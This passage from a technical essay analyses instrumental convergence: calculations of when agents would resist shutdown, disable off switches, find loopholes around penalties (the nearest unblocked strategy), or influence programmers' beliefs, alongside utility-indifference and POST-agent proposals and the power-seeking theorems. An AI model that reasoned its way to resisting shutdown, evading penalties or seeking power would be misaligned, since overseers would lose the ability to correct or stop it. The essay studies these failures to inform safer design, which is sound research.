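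The gum example also depends on treating small differences as zero. Suppose that an agent wants only the gum and has time to prepare. With one dollar, its chance of success is 0.99, because it might drop the dollar on the way. With a million dollars, its chance is 0.999. The extra money helps slightly, but if trying to get it has more than about a 0.9 percent chance of ruining the purchase (0.009 / 0.999), the agent is more likely to get the gum by sticking with the dollar.

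This calculation supports Sharadin's distinction between having resources and pursuing them, but the distinction may matter less for a more capable agent, which might reduce the risk of the attempt below 0.9 percent. It would then have a reason to pursue a million dollars to get a stick of gum, so whether the pursuit is worthwhile depends on the agent's abilities as well as its goal.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) generalizes this idea. Tarsney defines a convergent instrumental goal contrastively, by which of two options an agent is more likely to choose. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, that its goals come from a random process that favours no outcome over another, and that it breaks ties at random. If one option leaves open everything that the other does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. The gum buyer does not refute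 this result, because an agent with enough money either way is indifferent and may pick either option, while agents with more demanding goals make having more money the likelier choice overall.

Tarsney also describes a stronger advantage, in which one option lets the agent improve on the other's prospects in every direction. An agent with any preferences between outcomes is then almost certain to choose that option, and will accept some risk of a bad outcome to do so, as long as the risk is small enough. So the danger and difficulty of acquiring resources limit when an agent will pursue them, but do not rule it out.

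Tarsney emphasizes that both results have a demanding condition. Real choices nearly always close off some possibilities that the alternatives would leave open, so his rankings will seldom apply exactly. For example, having extreme resources closes off the goal of never having been rich, which moderate resources leave open. He expects the results to be most informative about agents with a good chance of nearly absolute power, and thinks they may reveal very little about agents in a world like today's, where pursuing power is risky and requires sacrifices. Sharadin's case is therefore strong for ordinary agents but weaker for the superintelligent agents Bostrom had in mind.

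The original argument doesn't address how strong the reasons are, and Sharadin sets the question aside, although he thinks that dangerous convergent reasons, if they exist, are probably very weak. Elson's account in *Probabilistic Promotion and Ability* shows why strength matters. On his view, we promote an outcome when we make it more likely than it would have been if we had done something else, which he says makes "promotion easy and reasons cheap". If an action only has to be better than one alternative, Bostrom's second step becomes almost trivially true, because most agents could do something worse for their goals, such as destroying themselves. But the agent then just as easily has a reason to acquire moderate resources, so we can't predict what it will do from the fact that it has these reasons.

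Sharadin's conclusion therefore needs narrowing. He shows that the usefulness of resources is not enough to establish that an agent with almost any goal would be dangerous. One also has to estimate how much more the agent would gain from extreme resources than from moderate ones, and what it would risk by pursuing them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) draws a similar lesson from other work by Gallow: arguments about power-seeking need more substantive assumptions about what the agents are like and what they want. Sharadin does not show that the estimated pressure would be low for a highly capable agent.

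### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake in calculating pressure is to count the same gain at every link of a chain, as in the sum that made a single drink of milk worth 4. The error grows with the number of steps. An analyst who divided the making of the 1,000 paperclips into 1,001 steps and valued each step at 1,000 would get 1,001,000. This is more than the penalty, so the analyst would wrongly predict that the maximizer kills the human.

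Two gains are separate to the extent that one still adds value when the other is guaranteed. If the shopper is certain to have milk, being at the store adds nothing, so the 0.9 for being at the store is not separate from the gain from having milk. If the shopper also has a parcel to collect there, the value of collecting it remains and belongs in the total.

Utilities can be compared only within one agent's utility function. For example, the penalty for killing is a thousand times the gain from the paperclips. But the maximizer's 1,000 is not a stronger pressure than the shopper's 0.3, because dividing the maximizer's whole utility function by a million would turn its gain into 0.001 without changing any of its choices. Tarsney uses this freedom to rescale to put all utilities between 0 and 1.

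"Pressure" here means the amount the maximizer would gain by using the human's atoms, not an urge to use them. It is 1,000 even if the maximizer has never considered using them, and it does not grow or become harder to resist if the maximizer leaves the human alone for ten years.

Predicting an agent's behaviour requires adding back the penalties and costs that the goal gain leaves out, then comparing the result with the best alternative. A positive goal gain alone is not enough to predict an action. For the paperclip maximizer, the value to compare is −999,000, not 1,000.

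## Checking what a penalty, a rule or a compensation does to the pressure

The paperclip maximizer won't kill a human for the atoms if doing so scores −999,000 overall, but the 1,000 paperclips would still be a gain. Designers can outweigh such a pressure with a penalty, keep the agent from considering the option, or change the utility function so that the option no longer gains anything. An agent may behave the same way under all three until it finds a new option.

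### Outweighing the gain

Suppose the maximizer finds the method described in LessWrong's entry on instrumental pressure, which yields only 900 paperclips but does not count as killing. The penalty doesn't apply, so the method scores +900. That is higher than the score for leaving the human alone, so the maximizer uses the method.

Raising the penalty to a billion would make no difference if the method certainly falls outside it, because a larger penalty helps only when the agent is unsure. If the method has a probability q of killing the human, its expected score is 900 − 1,000,000q, which is positive as long as q is below 0.0009. With a penalty of a billion, q would have to be below about one in a million. A large penalty therefore makes the agent careful near the boundary of "killing", but it doesn't move that boundary to where the designers wanted it.

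An agent that also decides what to think about by expected utility has a reason to look for such a method before it knows of one. This is *reflective* instrumental pressure. Suppose a search uses up the equivalent of 5 paperclips and has a 10 percent chance of finding the 900-paperclip method, so its expected gain is 0.1 × 900 − 5 = 85 paperclips. If the designers subtract 200 for searching for ways to evade penalties, the search scores −115 and the maximizer doesn't run it. But the maximizer would still gain the 85 if it could avoid the new penalty, which also covers only some actions. LessWrong's entry mentions an outside calculator that does something very like the search without counting as a search.

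Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue in *Corrigibility* that an agent with a penalty for deceiving its programmers still has an incentive to look for ways of influencing their beliefs that don't match the definition of deception. They object to this approach even when the search is likely to fail, because it is already a mistake to build a system that runs a search that would harm its programmers if it succeeded. They compare the penalty to fitting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns the bread, instead of repairing the heating coil.

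### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the general problem. When a penalty rules out an agent's best option, the next best is often a very similar one that just escapes the penalty. Its example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. At first the AI tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty of 100 for that. It moves on to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that isn't on the list, then to paying humans to administer the drugs. Several times, a patch seems to work until the AI's range of options grows.

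In symbols, the programmers observe that the utility function U_i has a bad optimum X_i, and they add a penalty term P_i:

U_{i+1} = U_i + P_i

The AI behaves acceptably until new options appear. Its optimum then moves to X_{i+1}, which differs from X_i only about as much as it must to avoid P_i. The two are similar because, as *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* observes, the banned behaviour probably had a high value by the AI's own measure, and whatever gave it that value is likely to be true of similar behaviours too.

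Arbital lists three preconditions: the AI must be searching for options that meet some criterion, there must be too many relevant neighbouring options for the designers to be sure they have described them all, and the designers must be unable to state exactly what they value in that domain. In tic-tac-toe, a ban on the centre square is complete, because no other square is almost the centre. Chess has far too many positions to list, but the rules define winning exactly, so a chess program doesn't need an endless series of patches. An analyst can therefore trust a penalty in a model as small as the shopping model after checking every option.

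Arbital suggests restricting the AI to a set of approved strategies, instead of banning specific strategies and allowing the rest. The AI then may not use a new strategy, even a good one, until someone approves it, so this protection makes the AI somewhat less useful.

In the page's comments, Paul Christiano agreed that maximizing a goal with ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed", but he expected reasonable developers not to try it. He saw the problem as an argument against one kind of design. Someone replied that other kinds of advanced agents may also end up maximizing something over a rich set of options, so the problem would return even in designs with no explicit goal or list of penalties.

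### Ruling out the search

Designers might instead restrict what the agent thinks about. Suppose the maximizer chooses its questions by a fixed rule rather than by expected utility, and the rule excludes ways of evading penalties. According to LessWrong's entry, there may then be no good analogue of a pressure to search for them. The system doesn't assign the search an expected utility, so the prospect of 900 paperclips can't raise it.

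Under the rule, using the human's atoms without killing anyone would still be worth 900, whether or not the maximizer looks for a way to do it. If the maximizer came across a method while working on something else, and still chose its actions by expected utility, it would use that method.

The entry also advises caution about declaring that a subsystem has no analogue of instrumental pressure, because such pressures may arise in systems that don't look explicitly consequentialist. One of Arbital's examples of a pseudoconsequentialist system is a program that learns to play Pong. It may not predict what moving the paddle will do, but it repeats moves that won before, so in a sense it makes them because they win. Similarly, training that reinforced whatever habits of thought preceded more paperclips could reinforce a habit that works like the excluded search, even though nothing had scored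 that habit in advance.

Restricting consequentialism more broadly is difficult for a different reason, because planning is much of what makes an advanced AI useful. Some designers propose an "oracle" that only answers questions, but many of its proposed uses involve asking it for plans that humans then carry out.

A rule can also conflict with the agent's goal. Arbital's *Utility indifference* considers programmers who add a shutdown function to an agent that still searches for ways to make paperclips. If the agent understands that shutting down means fewer paperclips, and it can modify its own code, it has a reason to remove the function. A rule about what to think has the same problem if the agent uses expected utility to decide whether to keep the rule.

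Some simple learning algorithms avoid this because they can't represent the interruption. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied Q-learning, which estimates the value of a situation by assuming that the best available action comes next. When programmers override its actions, a Q-learner doesn't lower its estimate of the situation's value, so it doesn't learn to avoid interruptions. Arbital attributes the result to a limitation that a more general AI would probably not have.

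### The coffee robot's off switch

A coffee-fetching robot, like the one in Ward and colleagues' example, illustrates the difference between outweighing a gain and removing it. Delivering coffee is worth 1, and the robot will deliver it unless someone presses the off switch, which has probability 0.2. Leaving the switch alone therefore has an expected value of 0.8, while disabling it has a value of 1, a gain of 0.2.

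With a penalty of 0.5 for disabling the switch, the net gain from disabling it is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the robot leaves the switch alone. But the penalty doesn't remove the 0.2 gain from avoiding shutdown. If another way to avoid shutdown reduced the value by 0.05 and didn't count as disabling the switch, it would be worth 0.95, more than the 0.8 for leaving the switch alone.

Because the penalty is fixed, it can also fail without a workaround, and it is least reliable when people most want to use the switch. If something alarms the people nearby and the probability that they press the switch rises to 0.6, leaving the switch alone is worth only 0.4. Disabling it is still worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the robot disables it.

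The alternative is to remove the gain, so that the pressure does not arise. Arbital's *Averting instrumental pressures* sets this as a research aim for the pressure to resist shutdown and for others, such as the pressure to make the programmers believe that an AI is aligned whether or not it is. Designers can try to remove the robot's gain by compensating it when someone switches it off. The table gives the expected utility of three actions for different amounts of compensation.

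| Utility if switched off | Leave the switch alone | Disable it | Press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Only a compensation of exactly 1 brings the gain from disabling the switch to 0, so the robot prefers to leave the switch alone if disabling it takes any effort. With less compensation, it still gains something by disabling the switch, and with more, it gains by pressing the switch itself. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that an agent will accept a loss to make the press less likely if the reward for shutdown is low enough, and to make it more likely if the reward is high enough. In the second case, an agent that can't reach its own button might do harm so that people press it.

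Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, nevertheless defend building agents that want to be shut down. They argue that if such an agent escaped human control, it would shut itself down instead of harming anyone, and the shutdown would also alert people to its dangerous capabilities. They acknowledge the objection about manipulation but think it is less serious than it looks.

### The formula for utility indifference

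A fixed compensation of 1 works only while continuing is worth 1. If the coffee machine breaks and the robot's chance of making coffee falls to 0.4, the robot would rather be switched off. The compensation therefore has to match the value the robot expects from continuing.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a way to do this. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turned against humanity. The AI would have a reason to take control of the detonator, the explosives or the person. To remove that reason, Armstrong changes the AI's utility function u in the worlds where some chosen event happens, such as a quantum measurement that sets off the explosives:

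v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

Here ω is a world in which the event happens. E₁ contains all the worlds with the same history up to that point in which it happens, and E₀ contains those in which it doesn't. U is the expected utility of each set, supposing the agent is in it. In all other worlds, v equals u. For the robot with the broken coffee machine, a world in which someone switches the robot off scores 0 − 0 + 0.4 = 0.4, the same as continuing.

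Armstrong proves that the agent's decisions before the event then don't depend on the event's probability. He prefers a quantum measurement because its probability would stay constant, and he warns that a self-improving AI might undermine the arrangement.

An off switch is harder, because the agent can influence whether someone presses it. Soares and colleagues use one utility function for normal operation, U_N, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. If a is what the agent does before anyone can press the button, then:

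- U = U_N if nobody presses the button
- U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does
- f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

The correction f(a) adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent's expected utility is then E[U_N | no press; a] whether or not the button is pressed, so it won't give up any expected utility to change the probability of a press. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down, because f(a) is fixed by then and only U_S depends on what it does next.

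### Why an indifferent agent neglects the switch

Nothing in E[U_N | no press; a] depends on what would happen after a press. Suppose the coffee robot could install a faster motor controller that ignores the off switch. The controller would raise the value of normal operation from 1 to 1.01. The designers have set U_S at 0 for a robot that stops when someone presses the switch and at −100 for one that keeps rolling. If someone presses it, the robot's utility is:

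- with the old controller, 0 + (1 − 0) = 1
- with the new controller, −100 + (1.01 − (−100)) = 1.01

The correction makes up for the whole 100, so the robot installs the new controller. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent would do this no matter how small the benefit or how bad the failure to shut down. The robot also wouldn't spend a second repairing a loose wire in the switch, because indifference removes any reason to keep the switch working as well as the reason to disable it.

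Another flaw in the formula is that it rewards the agent for arranging what a button press would indicate. In Soares and colleagues' example, a coin toss gives the agent 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. But the agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. If the button isn't pressed, the coin must then have landed heads, so under the formula building the arm is worth 10, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. The agent makes this mistake because it scores actions by ordinary conditional probabilities, like the evidential shopper who valued a receipt as evidence of a purchase.

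Soares and colleagues think a form of counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem with the coin. They consider the neglect of the switch harder to fix, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. A commenter on Arbital's page objected more broadly that, if the aim is an AI with some humility about its own judgment, balancing two utilities treats a symptom of the missing humility rather than its cause.

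### Thornley's proposal

Exact balance is also fragile, since any improvement to the longer or the shorter life makes the agent prefer the improved one. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents that would still lack a preference after any such improvement. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many lives of equal length, but none between lives of different lengths.

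Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint. A single utility scale can't represent these choices, because pistachio would need the same utility as both kinds of mint. A POST agent similarly lacks a preference between a shorter and a longer life, however good the longer life becomes.

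The designers train the agent by rewarding it less for repeatedly choosing the same length and by preventing it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards shutdownable agents*, tested this kind of training in gridworlds, small games in which an agent moves between squares and collects coins. The agents learned to choose each game length almost equally often and to collect nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

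An agent that chose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown would be no use. Thornley answers that a competent agent never regards a length as impossible, so every option leaves some chance of both an early and a late shutdown. He argues that a competent POST agent will then be *neutral*, meaning that it won't pay to move probability from one length to another. His example is an agent that cares only about paperclips:

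| Option | Total if shut down early | Total if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer resists, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length and finds that resisting yields one fewer paperclip either way, so it allows shutdown. It doesn't count a later shutdown as a gain, so nothing offsets the loss. The argument requires that resisting leave the agent with less of what it wants at each length, but Thornley thinks it nearly always will, since resisting takes time and energy that the agent could use for its goal.

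Such an agent can still invest for the future. In another of Thornley's examples, it can earn a user $1 now, or $3 later if it is still running. He derives a stronger condition under which the agent adds up the utilities across the possible lengths and ignores how likely each one is. Taking the dollar now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

### Objections to Thornley's proposal

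Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, likens comparing options length by length to the reasoning of a tax dodger who notices that he will be richer if he doesn't pay, whether or not he goes to jail, but forgets that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had already considered a similar case, about paying someone to protect a car. He answers that the owner prefers paying and keeping the windshield to not paying and losing it. A POST agent has no such preference between a long life and a short one, so by its own standards it isn't overlooking anything.

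That defends the agent's consistency, but Thorstad's main concern is its performance. In one gridworld, pressing a button extends the game from two steps to five and lets the agent collect an extra coin. An ordinary agent learns to press it, while a neutral one presses it only some of the time. Thorstad points out that adding coins to the longer game can make the loss as large as one likes. He calls this a high "safety tax", and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Some of the loss is unavoidable, since an agent that never sacrifices anything to run longer must give up whatever running longer would have earned. Neutrality also affects ordinary maintenance. If a flat battery counts as a shutdown, a neutral coffee robot won't stop to recharge merely to keep running.

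A more technical objection is that the agent may treat having resisted successfully as evidence of its own power. Suppose it therefore expects 10 paperclips from resisting followed by a late shutdown. Allowing shutdown still gives 3 if shutdown is late, so resisting is now better if shutdown is late and worse if it is early. Neutrality no longer determines what the agent chooses, and the summed totals are 10 for resisting and 4 for allowing shutdown. Thornley replies that surviving after very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. In his example, that raises its chance of a late shutdown only from 0.1 to 0.1001. But he chose those numbers for illustration, and an agent that could resist effectively with little effort would be more worrying.

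Thornley also discusses accidental resistance, as when an agent builds a paperclip factory on top of its only off button. He recommends having several ways to shut an agent down. A neutral agent might create other agents that are not neutral, but he expects it to copy itself, because copying is easy and the copies would be neutral too. Like the indifferent agent, the neutral agent also seems to have no reason to repair a broken switch, because the repair takes effort and only makes an early shutdown more likely. Thornley limits his claim to shutdown and does not address the repair of safety measures.

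Thorstad also doubts that the problem is severe enough to justify the loss of performance. If the coffee robot learns from a shutdown request that continuing carries a 50 percent chance of scalding someone, and it scores that outcome at −5, continuing is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, so it would prefer to stop even without compensation. This works only if the robot's utility function counts the harm, and Thornley intends his proposal for agents in which the attempt to instil such concern has failed. He calls it a third line of defence, after training agents to do what people want and training them to be averse to resisting shutdown. How much performance to give up for it depends on how likely those first two are to fail, and neither Thorstad nor Thornley gives that probability in his formal argument.

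## Moving from one agent's goal to claims about most goals

The coffee robot's designers know its goal, so they can calculate that it gains 0.2 by disabling its off switch. Nobody can do this calculation for a future machine with an unknown goal. But one might still expect that machine to resist shutdown, on the grounds that a machine with almost any goal would.

Moving from "this robot is under pressure to keep running" to "most agents are" requires a rule for counting goals, a specified situation, and an alternative to compare with continuing to run. Without the rule, "most" has no meaning, because there are infinitely many possible goals. The situation matters because an agent's options and beliefs determine what helps it. The stronger claim that most agents will keep themselves running also requires that, for most goals, staying on is part of the agent's best plan after all its drawbacks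 are counted, and that the agent recognises that plan and acts on it.

### Bostrom's thesis and Arbital's version

The best-known claim of this type is the *instrumental convergence thesis* in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that some things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's candidates include survival, better cognition, better technology and more resources. For example, an agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it is still around.

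Bostrom meant the thesis for cases where we know virtually nothing about an agent's final goals. If we trusted the designers to build in the goal they intended, or if the agent were a copy of a human mind, we could predict its behaviour in other ways.

Arbital expresses the idea in terms of strategies. Let U_k be the utility function of agent k, and let π_k be the policy that maximizes its expected utility:

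π_k = argmax_π E[U_k | π]

A class X of possible policies is a *convergent instrumental strategy* if π_k falls inside X for most goals. The best ways of making paperclips, making diamonds and keeping a button pressed for as long as possible differ, but all three probably involve moving energy efficiently. None of the three utility functions has a term for energy, and none needs one, just as air passengers need no separate desire for tickets.

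A critic can refute a claim of this kind by pointing to a strategy outside X that does better than any known strategy inside it. Suppose someone proposes that obeying property rights is convergent, because a paperclip maximizer that trades with people makes more paperclips than one that does nothing. If the maximizer could make even more by ignoring property rights, the proposal fails, at least until someone finds a better strategy that obeys them. This doesn't show that ignoring property rights is convergent, since a third strategy might beat both.

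Choosing a broad class for X also makes the claim easier to defend but less informative. Arbital considers a player at the start of a very complicated game who must choose between gathering more resources later and never gathering any. Gathering more seems a safe guess for almost any goal, but "gathering more" covers every amount from a gram of iron to a galaxy. Sharadin's complaint about comparisons with having no resources applies here too.

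### One outcome against three

A small example illustrates a claim about most goals. An agent has two moves. The first leads to outcome *a*, and the second lets the agent choose among *b*, *c* and *d*. We don't know the agent's goal, so we draw the utility of each outcome independently and uniformly from 0 to 1.

Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. The second move is better whenever the favourite is *b*, *c* or *d*, which is true of 3/4 of the goals. Averaged over goals, the expected utility is 0.5 for the first move and 0.75 for the second, because the highest of n such draws averages n/(n + 1). The second move therefore gains 0.25 on average.

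The 3/4 is the share of goals that favour the second move, and the 0.25 is the average strength of pressure across all goals. Goals that favour the second move gain 0.4 from it on average, and the rest lose an average of 0.2.

Suppose the second move also lowers every agent's utility by c. The share of agents that still choose it is 3/4 − c + c⁴/4, which is about 50 percent when c is 0.25 and about 27 percent when c is 0.5. Before c is subtracted, three quarters of the agents still prefer having the choice among three outcomes, but when c is 0.5, most of them no longer choose the second move.

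The share and the strength can also change separately, even if the options stay the same. If the utilities lie between 0.50 and 0.51, the share stays at 3/4, but the average gain falls to 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.01 for moving deters everyone. Conversely, if a move gains 1 for a tenth of goals and loses 0.05 for the others, its average gain is 0.055, although nine agents in ten would refuse it. These averages are meaningful only because the example puts every agent on the same scale from 0 to 1. The share doesn't depend on that convention as long as moves carry no penalty, since stretching one agent's scale doesn't change its favourite outcome.

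### Counting goals by swapping rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, avoid the strong assumption of a uniform draw. They study Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among a finite set of states and collects a reward in each. To define "most", they take any assignment of rewards to states and list every assignment made by rearranging those rewards. A statement holds for most reward functions if, in every such list, at least as many assignments count for it as against it.

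In the example, suppose one outcome is worth 1 and the other three are worth 0. The second move is better in three of the four possible assignments. If three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0, the second move is better in one assignment and the moves tie in the other three. The share of assignments in which each move is better varies with the rewards, but the first move's share is never larger than the second's.

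The proof relies on symmetry. If a goal makes *a* better than *b*, *c* and *d*, swapping the rewards of *a* and *b* produces a goal that favours the second move. The swap turns different goals into different goals, so the goals that favour the first move can't outnumber those that favour the second. The same reasoning works in larger environments whenever the options after one action contain a relabelled copy of the options after another.

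Turner and colleagues also define a measure of power. The *POWER* of a state s is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount rate γ determines how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. The expectation averages over the possible reward functions. When rewards are drawn uniformly, a state with no exit has a POWER of 0.5, and a state from which the agent can move to any of three permanent states has a POWER of 0.75.

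The theorem about copies holds at every discount rate, but few environments have the exact symmetry it needs. A second theorem covers more environments and applies to agents that maximize their average reward over the long run. Such agents tend not to end up in any particular permanent state if they can reach several. Designers often model shutdown as a permanent state, so the best policy for most reward functions avoids it. In Pac-Man, the best policy for most reward functions is to stay alive rather than die immediately, even though few of these functions resemble the game's score.

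These results concern optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also describe an environment in which going to a state with more POWER is a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because POWER is an average, so a few goals with a great deal to gain can raise it.

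*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) relaxes the requirement of optimality by extending the results to *retargetable* procedures, which a change of parameters can redirect from one outcome to another. The extended results cover any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) reports that the share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking grows as more power is at stake. Turner also predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, a claim that goes well beyond the theorems.

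#### Two objections to counting

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything else the agent could do, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. Perhaps agents would go there, in which case designers have an easy way to make them harmless. Or perhaps a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them similarly, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

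In the small example, if *b*, *c* and *d* are three ways of counting sheep and the agent values them equally, the second move is better for only half of all goals and its average gain is 0. Running and being off do seem to differ in ways that matter to many goals, such as how many paperclips exist afterwards, and a defender of the theorems can point this out. But that is a claim about what goals are like, and it doesn't follow from the theorems.

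Thorstad also objects that swapping an agent's values doesn't necessarily produce a goal the agent could easily have had. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if the two values were swapped, but that doesn't make the person likely to rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more assignments of values under which the person would commit a crime, without making the person any more dangerous.

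Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this. They offer the count as a starting point for someone with no other information and acknowledge that designers try to specify good reward functions. They add that specifying one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking may be hard. The theorems therefore support a prediction about an AI only to the extent that its designers fail to control which goal it acquires.

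### Drawing desires at random

A different rule for counting goals leads to a more sceptical result. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligence whose desires are a random draw. He assigns a number to each possible world, meaning each complete way things could turn out, and makes three assumptions:

- Every world has the same expected value.
- A world's value is as likely to exceed that average by any given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount.
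- The value of one world carries no information about the value of another.

The worlds include the agent's own choices, so an agent that wants to calculate pi might also dislike interrupting its calculations to collect hardware.

Under these assumptions, an agent making a single choice between two options is equally likely to prefer either. This is consistent with the 3/4 in the example, because outcome *a* has an even chance of beating each of *b*, *c* and *d* individually, but only a one in four chance of beating all three. One-off choices therefore can't show whether agents try to improve their position for later, so Gallow turns to sequences of choices, where he finds three biases.

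The agent is more likely to choose a move that allows more choices later, and this holds for two types of agent. Some settle on a whole plan at the start and stick to it, and most of the available plans begin with such a move. Others work out what they would choose later and compare *a* with the best of the other options.

The agent also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it will later choose between two prizes, and changing its desires now would make it certain to pick the first. If it keeps its desires, it will pick whichever prize it prefers. Keeping them therefore gives it the better of two randomly drawn values, while changing them gives it a single draw. If all three draws come independently from the same distribution, keeping its desires is the better choice two times in three.

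When there are at least three options, the agent is more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. Gallow derives this for normally distributed desires. An option that leads to worlds with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on has an expected utility whose spread is proportional to √(p₁² + p₂² + …). This square root is 1 for an option that leads to one world for certain, and about 0.71 for a coin toss between two worlds. An option with a wider spread is more likely to have the highest expected utility, and also more likely to have the lowest. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration, the agent chooses three options with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 percent.

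None of these biases amounts to seeking survival or resources. In Gallow's clearest example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Many plans begin with roulette and only one begins with safety, so an agent that commits to a plan is much more likely to play. Gallow also doubts that cognitive enhancement leaves less to chance, because an agent can't easily predict what it will choose once it is smarter. He concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's later claim that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

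His conclusion depends heavily on his third assumption, which makes goals like paperclip maximization extremely rare because such goals link the values of many worlds. If ten worlds differ only in their number of paperclips, the chance that independently drawn values will rank them from fewest to most is 1 in 3,628,800. Arbital's version counts goals that have a short description, and Bostrom thinks an AI with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human values. Resources look more useful for these simple goals.

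But some simple goals support Gallow's position. One of his own examples is an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would just delay the delivery. Counting only simple goals therefore doesn't settle the question until someone specifies how common each one is.

### Options that cannot be ranked

Tarsney needs less than Gallow does. He doesn't require the values of different outcomes to be independent, only that the process generating the goal treats all outcomes alike, rules no utility function out, and almost never produces total indifference. Tarsney then distinguishes three strengths of convergence, for a choice between two options that some ranking puts in order:

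- *Weak* convergence means that the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher option as the lower one.
- *Strict* convergence means that it is more likely to choose the higher option.
- *Absolute* convergence means that it chooses the higher option with probability 1.

Leaving more possibilities open is strictly convergent in this sense, and improving on the other option in every direction is absolutely convergent. Gallow warns that claims like these can be empty. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends at no cost, then power is useful by definition, but free birthday candles are useful by definition too. Tarsney answers that his results also cover more specific goals. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened after its destruction, and an agent that receives free information can ignore it. Survival and information therefore remove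 few or none of the agent's options and usually add some. Both arguments are idealized, since information is rarely free.

Counting relabelled options, as Turner and colleagues do, extends the ranking but weakens the conclusion. Suppose one move gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A second move lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 are swapped in the first move, the second move includes everything in the first and adds a lottery. But an agent takes the first move if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and otherwise the second, so the two moves are equally likely. The extra lottery appeals only to agents that would have taken the second move anyway.

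Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all possible situations can be convergent for every such process. With four outcomes, his proof compares two powers:

| Power | An agent that finds one outcome worth 0 and three worth 1 | An agent that finds one outcome worth 1 and three worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely | 1 | 1/3 |
| Raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each | 5/6 | 1/2 |

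The agent that is easy to please wants to rule out the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. We can't say which power "most agents" would choose until we know how common the two types are.

Both types would prefer *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, to either of these. Tarsney's results are therefore most informative about agents that could come close to absolute power.

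### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom infers what an agent will probably pursue from what would help it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* separates three claims that this inference conflates. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things would help achieve a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* adds that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

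Thorstad gives the example of robbing a bank. The money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't do it even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Many people pursue money, but few do so if it would greatly harm others, and fewer still want control over the whole world. Similarly, in the one-against-three example, the choice among three outcomes was worth more to three quarters of the agents, but only 27 percent pursued it when doing so carried a cost of 0.5.

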